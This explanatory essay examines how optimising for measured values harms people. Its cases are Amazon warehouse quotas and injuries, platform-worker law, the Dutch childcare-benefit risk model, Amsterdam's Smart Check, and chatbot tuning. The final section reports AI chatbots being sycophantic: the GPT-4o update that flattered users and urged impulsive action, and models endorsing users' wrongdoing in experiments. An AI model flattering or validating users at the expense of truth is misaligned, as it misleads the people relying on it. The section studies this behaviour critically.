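Amazon's total injury rate fell by about a quarter between 2021 and 2024, which is a real improvement. The rate of injuries that led to time off, which Amazon emphasises and calls the most serious, halved, but the rate of injuries that led to lighter duties did not fall. Perhaps injuries have become milder, or Amazon now finds lighter work for people it would once have sent home. The rate of lost-time injuries is also a measured value, and a company can lower it in either way.

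The overall injury rate seems to have kept falling. AllMind's *‘Get back to work’*, a summary of a Guardian article, puts the US figure at 5 per 100 in 2025. In Britain, Amazon says its rate of reportable injuries was more than 75 per cent below that of warehousing businesses in 2023/24. The British measure counts injuries only if they keep someone off work for more than seven days, so it would exclude most injuries that lead to lighter duties.

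### Whether the pace causes the injuries

A high injury rate does not by itself show that software or quotas cause injuries, and Amazon's own researchers disagreed about whether they do. In 2020, its Project Soteria team studied 42 possible factors. That March, during the pandemic, Amazon had stopped automatically disciplining people for working slowly and had temporarily given them unlimited unpaid time off, which created something close to an experiment. Injury rates fell, and the team concluded that both changes had helped. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed.

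The team asked to keep the pause on discipline. Amazon's leaders refused, and asked for ways to reduce injuries that would not hurt productivity or on-time delivery. In August 2020 the researchers reported on how to "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. Reducing injuries had changed from the objective to a constraint. A strict constraint can protect people well, but this one only required injuries to stay constant, so a solution could satisfy it without preventing any. The researchers calculated that the rate for pickers could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only with full staffing and about seven times as much unpaid time off. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

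In 2022 another internal team, Core AI, reviewed Soteria's work and found the opposite pattern. People who handled 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who handled 100. The reviewers suggested that some workers are both slower and more prone to injury, a trait they called "frailty".

Both teams could be partly right. Core AI compared injuries with people's actual speed on the same day, so a picker who had slowed down because her shoulder hurt would count as a slow worker who got injured. The reviewers acknowledged this problem and their lack of data on the speeds Amazon expected. A demanding target may cause injuries by making people rush, even if naturally fast workers get injured less often. Soteria's analysis also has a weakness, because much else changed in the spring of 2020. Amazon economist Austin Nichols testified that the team had not controlled for such differences.

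Another Amazon study, Project Elderwand, tried to find how much picking a person's back could tolerate. It recommended a maximum of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, when pickers were averaging 2,398, and estimated that this limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19 per cent. Amazon then tested software that imposed breaks to enforce the limit. The company says the test showed the intervention was ineffective, but its own witness testified that the software failed to enforce the limit, so the test provides little evidence about whether slower work would prevent injuries.

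In a trial of job rotation, muscle and joint injuries halved when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task. Their average rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but rose above 300 by the end. A manager judged on weekly output would probably have ended the trial before the rate recovered. Amazon says it has introduced some job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

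Amazon points out that its injury rate fell over the same years in which its deliveries got faster. It says this is because it now stores products closer to customers and has cut the number of steps in between. If so, deliveries can get faster without people working faster, and the trend is little evidence of how working pace affects injuries.

The company has better evidence from a case in Washington state. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the state regulator's citations, ruling that it had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision was upheld on appeal. OSHA later withdrew all but one of its own ergonomic citations in a settlement. The Washington ruling does not prove that the work was safe, but both sides could question each other's experts. The Senate staff, by contrast, relied heavily on 135 interviews with workers who had come forward, and these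 cannot show how common such experiences are among more than 800,000 employees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called the Senate report partisan. The report's injury statistics and internal documents are harder to dismiss than its interviews.

Peer-reviewed evidence is limited. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, in *ILR Review*, compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones and found about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones. Robots spare people long walks and some heavy lifting, but they also bring work to them faster and make it more repetitive, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of monitoring. On balance, the evidence suggests that very fast, repetitive work causes some of the injuries, but it is less certain how much the threat of discipline adds. Amazon could test this by randomly assigning lower targets to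 some of its buildings.

### Drivers and couriers

In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch write that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and that many are paid below the minimum wage and lack both sick pay and injury insurance. A platform can also cut off their earnings overnight by deactivating their account. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) quotes a rider who earned €8 to €10 an hour before tax and worried about having an accident: "The company will not pay anything for me."

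Platform workers can usually choose when to log on, but they have little control over how much they earn per hour. The app offers a job at a price, often with only seconds to accept, and the worker cannot see how it set the price. The legal scholar Veena Dubal, who studied ride-hailing drivers in California, found that people doing similar work could get different pay. The drivers could not plan their income, and some compared the job to gambling.

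An app can also dismiss workers without giving them anyone to argue with. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, and held that European data protection law entitled the drivers to an explanation.

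Dismissal costs people income whether a person or software decides it, but the argument from dignity is that someone should consider a person's case before they lose their livelihood. In October 2022 a 26-year-old courier for the delivery company Glovo died after a collision in Florence during a delivery. Soon afterwards the company sent him an automatic email saying that it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The closure could no longer cost him any income, but most people would still say it wronged him. The same complaint arises in warehouses. "My pee does not have a schedule," one Amazon worker told the Senate HELP Committee, after having to explain a medical condition to managers and being told to wait for scheduled breaks.

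*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause among the ways AI can violate people's rights. Software that applies the same rule to everyone may be fairer to some workers than human bosses, who can also be arbitrary and cruel. That is a reason to let software inform decisions about people, but not to leave them with nobody to appeal to.

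Many drivers value the freedom to choose their hours. Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen (2019) used hourly records of Uber drivers to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at different times. They calculated that drivers gained more than twice as much from flexible work as they would from less flexible work. Two of these researchers had worked for Uber, but the result is plausible, since people who need flexibility are more likely to become drivers. It may not hold for workers in general. In an experiment with applicants for call-centre jobs, Mas and Pallais (2017) found that most would not accept lower pay to choose their own hours. But the average applicant would give up about a fifth of their pay to avoid an employer who changed their schedule at short notice.

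British experience suggests that employment rights and flexible hours can coexist to some extent, though platforms often argue that such rights would end this flexibility. After losing a Supreme Court case in 2021, Uber began to give its British drivers holiday pay and a guaranteed minimum wage, and they could still choose when to work. The wage guarantee covered the time after they accepted a trip but not the time they spent waiting for one, so they still bore part of the risk of low demand.

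### Laws on warehouse quotas

California passed a warehouse quota law in 2021 after Amazon workers complained of skipping bathroom breaks or risking injury to keep up, according to Engadget's *Senate probe*. Employers must describe each quota to workers in writing and may not enforce one that stops people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Companies can still optimise for speed, but only within limits that workers can know and invoke.

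In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, saying again that it had no fixed quotas. The state's labour commissioner considered Amazon's system of comparing workers with their peers exactly the kind of practice the law was meant to prevent. If a ranking didn't count as a quota, employers could easily avoid the law by replacing quotas with rankings.

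Federal penalties are much smaller. OSHA proposed less than $300,000 in penalties for more than 50 violations by Amazon over two years, and the company made a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023. A bill called the Warehouse Worker Protection Act would ban dangerous speed quotas nationwide and require companies to disclose other quotas, according to the office of Senator Markey (2024), who is one of its sponsors. The Nation reports that it would also ban tracking the seconds between scans, which goes further than California's law because it would remove one of the measured values. The Congress that considered the bill in 2024 ended without passing it.

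### Laws on platform work

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and a platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Employee status also gives a platform a financial reason to reduce injuries and unpaid waiting, because it then owes the worker sick pay and a minimum wage.

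The directive also requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons, and workers can ask for a review and expect an answer within two weeks. These protections also cover self-employed people. The Amsterdam case showed that a company can nominally satisfy a rule requiring human decisions by having someone approve whatever the software recommends, so the protection depends largely on whether reviewers have the time and authority to disagree.

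Another rule, which comes closer to changing the software's objective, bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their physical or mental health. The rule protects only people with an employment relationship, which makes the presumption of employment more important. The directive does not cover ordinary warehouse employees, even if similar software manages them.

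All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the countries without a law at the start of December were debating one. Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*) and can take them to court if they don't. In the meantime, couriers in most of the EU generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform.

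On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all have a vote, adopted a treaty called the Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy. *Historic victory for platform workers*, published by the ITF, a federation of transport unions, describes it as the first binding international labour standard for platform work. The treaty will bind only those of the ILO's 187 member countries that ratify it, and they will then have to bring their own laws into line. The ILO can examine their compliance and criticise them publicly, but it cannot fine a platform or restore a courier's account.

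## The Dutch system that scored families for benefit fraud

For years the Dutch tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. About 583,000 Dutch households received the benefit when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the authority, judged the tax authority's misuse of personal data especially harshly, partly because families who depend on a state benefit cannot switch to another state, according to Nextens. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Software that scored claims for risk contributed to the harm, but the law and the officials who applied it probably contributed more.

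### How the model selected claims

The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) is the fullest official account of the model. It is a letter to the lower house of parliament from Alexandra van Huffelen, then the junior minister responsible. Staff built the model in 2013 from past claims that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The software identified features that were more common among the incorrect claims and gave the most weight to those that best separated the two groups. For example, if errors were more frequent when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, a longer distance raised the score. The features also included income, benefit debts, the type of childcare, and whether the parent had a partner. The poorest parents contribute the least to childcare fees, and a small contribution often raised the score considerably.

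Another feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. People with both Dut​ch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Officials included nationality partly because of a recent benefit fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because staff thought foreigners made more mistakes on their claims. The 1,000 highest scores included a disproportionate number of people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000.

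From April 2013 to November 2019 the model gave claims a score between 0 and 1 every month, before the office made its payments. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had staff for. The office withheld payment on new claims during the check, sometimes for several months. Parents with an existing claim kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

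The officials who checked the claims saw neither the score nor the reason for it. This can be defended, since a reviewer who knows that a claim scored 0.9 may look for guilt, but it also meant that the officials could not tell a mother what had looked wrong about her claim. They asked her for documents instead. The office wrongly cut her benefit if she did not send them or if it failed to record them properly.

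The office used the results of these checks to retrain the model. If the office recorded a claim as incorrect because it had lost a document, its mistake could have raised the scores of similar families. Officials also checked some randomly chosen claims, which would have limited this effect. The weight on nationality shrank as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreigners, until officials removed the feature from the childcare model in October 2018. So feedback can reduce a bias, but in this case foreigners faced extra checks because of their nationality for five years.

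### What the office counted

The model predicted errors, and most errors are not fraud. A parent might forget to report a change in childcare hours, for example. The office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of the selected claims and the yield, but not the harm of treating an honest family as a suspect. Van Huffelen admitted that the office had reflected too little on the model's purpose.

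Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 claims each score 0.4 and that the scores are accurate. Officials who check them all will find 400 incorrect claims, and if they recover €2,000 from each, the yield is €800,000. The other 600 families made no mistake, but their money arrives late, and some of them miss the rent or borrow at high interest. If the delay costs each of these families €1,500, they lose €900,000 in total, more than the office recovers. The yield does not include these losses, so an office that measured only the yield could not have noticed if families' real losses also exceeded the money it recovered.

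### What the model caused and what the law caused

The office used the model to choose which parents to check, and separate rules determined the consequences. Under the office's reading of the law, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the fees lost the whole benefit for that year. For example, a mother's childcare might cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000. If she had proof of paying only €800 of her €1,000 share, the office could demand all €9,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials could also attribute a debt to intent or gross negligence and then refuse the parent an affordable repayment plan.

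The office accused many families without using the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency. A court in The Hague decided a case in November 2026 in which the office had demanded large repayments from one mother for 2007 and every year from 2011 to 2017. The model did not exist until 2013, and the office used it only for provisional awards, not for the final check after the end of the year.

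Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of the scoring system. Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers on the same research, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The second description fits the evidence better. If the law had been more lenient, the model would still have caused delays and unequal scrutiny, but few families would have been ruined. Random checks under the actual law would still have ruined some families, though probably fewer poor and foreign ones.

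### The harm in numbers

The redress figures are the best official measure of the scandal's size. They include everyone the state recognises as a victim, whether or not the model selected them.

| Measure, at the end of 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied for redress | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average basic compensation | about €40,400 |
| Recognised victims awarded more than €90,000 | 1,864 |
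| Total cost of the redress operation | about €6.9 billion |

Most of these figures come from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The total cost comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministerial answers to parliament. Basic compensation accounts for only about €1.7 billion of the total. The state has also had to clear debts, pay victims' children and run the recovery operation. The original demands often came to tens of thousands of euros per family, and the office sometimes collected them by withholding other benefits, such as help with the rent.

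The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, so generous assessments are expensive. If NRC is right, the number of real victims among those recognised could be fewer than 24,000, which would still be very large.

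Statistics Netherlands at first counted 1,115 victims' children taken into care between 2015 and 2020, and the figure later passed 2,000 as the state recognised more victims. In 2022 it compared victims' families with similar ones and found no evidence that the scandal had made removal more likely. But a comparison of averages can miss families that debt pushed into crisis, and reviewing their files might identify them. The state had promised to review every file, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the state would not do so for now.

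In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for violations that included keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and using nationality in the risk model. In 2022 it imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because the state was in effect fining itself, the fines mattered mainly as a public finding that it had broken the law.

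### Reasons and a hearing

The complaint about dignity would stand even if the office had been right about the money. A father who had claimed for too many hours would owe a repayment, but respecting his dignity would still require the state to explain his mistake and let him reply before it took the money. In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a hearing respects people's dignity by treating them as having their own view to present.

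The benefits office stopped payments first and left parents to prove their innocence. It often asked for more evidence without telling them which document was missing, and the officials handling a claim did not know why the model had selected it. Parents could object and then appeal, but an objection could take years. Until 2019 the judges also applied the all-or-nothing rule, so a parent with a good explanation for a missing €200 would still lose the other €8,800.

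Hearings catch some mistakes, but that isn't their only value. In the redress operation, officials used a fuller assessment, in which parents could tell their own story, to recognise 14,805 victims whom they had not recognised at a quick first check. But if NRC is right, the same generous process also accepted thousands of people who were not victims. If accuracy were all that mattered, a good enough model could replace hearings. Most people would still object to losing their income because of a model's output without being given reasons, even if the model were never wrong.

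Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm with simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared each share with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and honestly reported no income in the second half would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. The government then demanded repayment unless people could disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A ban on machine learning would not have prevented this. In both countries, officials used software to question people in bulk and left them to prove their innocence. But machine learning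 can make such a system harder to challenge. People could find the flaw in Robodebt's averaging with basic arithmetic, but the families selected by the Dutch model could not see its weights, which changed over time.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could screen welfare applications properly. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to identify applications that needed further investigation, without what Trouw calls a "derailed manhunt for alleged fraudsters". It used 15 data points and left out sensitive ones such as nationality. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature to produce the score, so staff can see which features raised it. Officials could therefore tell applicants why the model had flagged them, which officials using the tax authority's risk model could not do.

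Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias, because other features can act as proxies for it. A postcode may reveal a lot about ethnicity, for instance. In early tests the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. Engineers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, until the difference shrank. According to Gemeente Amsterdam, the city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, with an employee checking its results. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often, as The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* summarises. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications with real problems. The city had wanted fewer and better-chosen investigations, so it dropped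 the project.

The new applicants probably differed from those in the training data, so a correction that worked on the old cases was wrong for the new ones. More data might have helped with that, but it cannot solve another problem, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described in 2017. Suppose that real problems are twice as common in group A as in group B, and that in each group a model finds half of them and half of its flags are correct.

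| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a real problem | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 50 |
| Share of honest applicants flagged | 12.5% | 5.6% |

A flag is equally reliable for both groups, yet an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. Engineers could lower the share of honest people flagged in group A to 5.6 per cent and keep half of the flags correct, but the model would then find only about 22 per cent of the real problems in group A, compared with 50 per cent in group B. When real problems are more common in one group, a model that flags some people correctly and others wrongly cannot have equally reliable flags, flag the same share of honest people and find the same share of real problems in both groups. Someone has to make the political decision about which kind of equality matters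 most.

Some critics objected to the project whatever its results. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, by Braun, Geiger and Guo, reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate informally advising the city, was astonished to learn that it planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. Benefit recipients may share his doubts. Research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that offering them a right of appeal increased their trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it. People can still need a right of appeal even if it doesn't make them trust the system more.

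The pilot still supports careful engineering in one respect, because Amsterdam measured who was wrongly flagged and stopped within months, while the tax authority used its model for more than six years. Dropping Smart Check did not make the old process fair, since caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate and may also be biased. Better engineering can reveal errors and provide reasons, but it could not make Smart Check good enough to use, and it would not have softened the all-or-nothing rule.

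### Courts, registers and a simpler model

SyRI was a separate system that the Dutch government used in poor neighbourhoods, combining data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* reports its February 2020 ruling that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the intrusion disproportionate because nobody outside the government could see or check how the system worked. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, they also saw a substantial risk that it would stigmatise people for their income or ethnicity. The judgment did not ban all fraud profiling, so a more transparent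 system with better safeguards might be lawful.

The Netherlands has since opened a public register in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check lists the dates of the pilot, the number of data points and the role of the employee who checked the results. Journalists and researchers can use the register to ask about a system before it goes wrong. It is less useful to a parent whose payment has stopped, because an entry describes how a model works in general, not why it selected her. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover many uses of AI to decide on public benefits.

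The benefits office also designed a simpler replacement for its risk model, and in 2021 tried it on 500 claims for housing benefit. It selects a claim if something specific looks odd, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. It has no variable weights and does not learn from past cases. The official knows why the model selected the claim and tells the applicant, who can then respond. Such rules may miss complicated errors that a learning model would find, and a badly chosen rule can still discriminate. In May 2026 a commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

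### Redress in 2026

The state had finished nearly all its basic assessments by the end of 2025, but many parents can also claim for further losses, such as a home or a career. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the state had settled about 3,300 of these claims. Delay has been a problem throughout. Judges have ordered the redress agency to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date in 14,083 of those cases, almost four in five.

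Parents claiming further losses can choose between two routes that apply the same principles. They can list their losses on a government website and expect an offer in about a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long and has a waiting list in some regions. Four in five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). This suggests that many victims want someone to hear them out, though some may also expect more money or distrust a government website. In September SGH was settling about 300 claims a month, but it needed to settle at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In October the government again told parliament that this target was under pressure, in a letter published by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen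 afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

The state has given victims' children a fixed payment but denied liability for their losses. On 25 November the court in The Hague ruled that it was liable to the children of the mother who had faced demands for eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the judges found that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies and not her children, but that the state must consider children's interests in any decision that affects them. They also found that the state could have foreseen that taking so much money for so long would leave the family in serious need. The judges called the case exceptional and said the ruling does not make the state liable to every victim's children. They have yet to decide how much these children lost, and urged both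 sides to settle.

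## A chatbot trained on users' approval

Unlike the families whom the Dutch model selected, chatbot users have some influence over how a model is scored, because developers collect their ratings and train models on them. But people often like answers that flatter them, so training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

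### How developers tune a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it to imitate example answers written by people or other models.

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one, so developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard method, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions best fit people's recorded choices. The reward model learns what people choose, which may differ from what is true or good for them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval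 Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people comparing answers can favour those that agree with them, even when those answers are no more truthful.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers many prompts, software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

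Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer about the risks scores 0.8 for quality but 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer about his bravery scores 0.5 for quality but 0.9 for approval. These invented figures give the following total scores.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
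| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. Near that point, a small change in the weights could turn a mostly candid chatbot into a mostly flattering one.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI again updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT ran on, to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Among other changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

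OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had flattered users, but it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

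The company had not caught any of this in testing. The update did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of those the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users also seemed to like the new version. But such trials measure users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use the model. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, so a fault that raised them would have looked like an improvement.

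Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it is the company's own early assessment. It does not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

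The episode is a clear case of optimisation for a measured value changing a general-purpose AI system in all its uses at once. Those uses included deeply personal advice, which OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus.

### Experiments on flattering advice

Restoring the earlier version did not get rid of sycophancy. GPT-4o was one of 11 models that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The team gave the models 11,587 questions and statements, and measured how often they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people. (This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because one of the human rates was zero and nothing can be 49 per cent more than zero.)

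The zero comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work, but that figure counts only answers that clearly took a side. The typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

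Flattery of this kind can be hard to notice. The models that Stanford University (2026) describes rarely told people outright that they were right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

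Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their plans before collecting data. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the Reddit forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were in the group given sycophantic replies, on a seven-point scale.

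| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed the effects on judgement. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI that wrote them 6 to 9 per cent more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on such ratings therefore has a reason to keep the flattery.

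The effects were smallest in the live chats, which were also the most realistic. The live chats are also weaker evidence that anyone's judgement got worse, because nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments compared an endorsing chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic.

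The comparison with Reddit users is also open to question, since a friend would probably be kinder than a stranger. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. They argue that outsiders are a reasonable choice because many people see AI as a neutral source, and they report similar results when paid online workers made the judgements.

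### What newer trials add

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In the longest of the paper's studies, with 1,364 people, those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic group became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. They spent just as much time with other people, but rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

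That difference is small. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after a neutral conversation. This strengthens the suspicion that disapproval produced some of the gap in the *Science* experiments, although the two teams measured different things.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that sycophancy entrenches people's views. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot then gave 63 per cent more arguments for that leaning than against it. Even so, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions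 were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

A one-sided adviser can still mention facts that people had overlooked, and in tasks with a correct answer the chatbot made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but were still no further apart than without a chatbot. The result covers a wide range of decisions, but it probably applies less to a quarrel with a sister, where people have their self-image to protect.

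Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people did not want the extra sycophancy and considered the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' final study, 54.6 per cent of people who tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them.

Naveed and Fain's study helps reconcile these results. They gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. They then measured how often it agreed with users' stated views on a set of survey questions, and how accurate it was when users kept insisting on a wrong answer.

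| Version of the chatbot | Agreed with users' views | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

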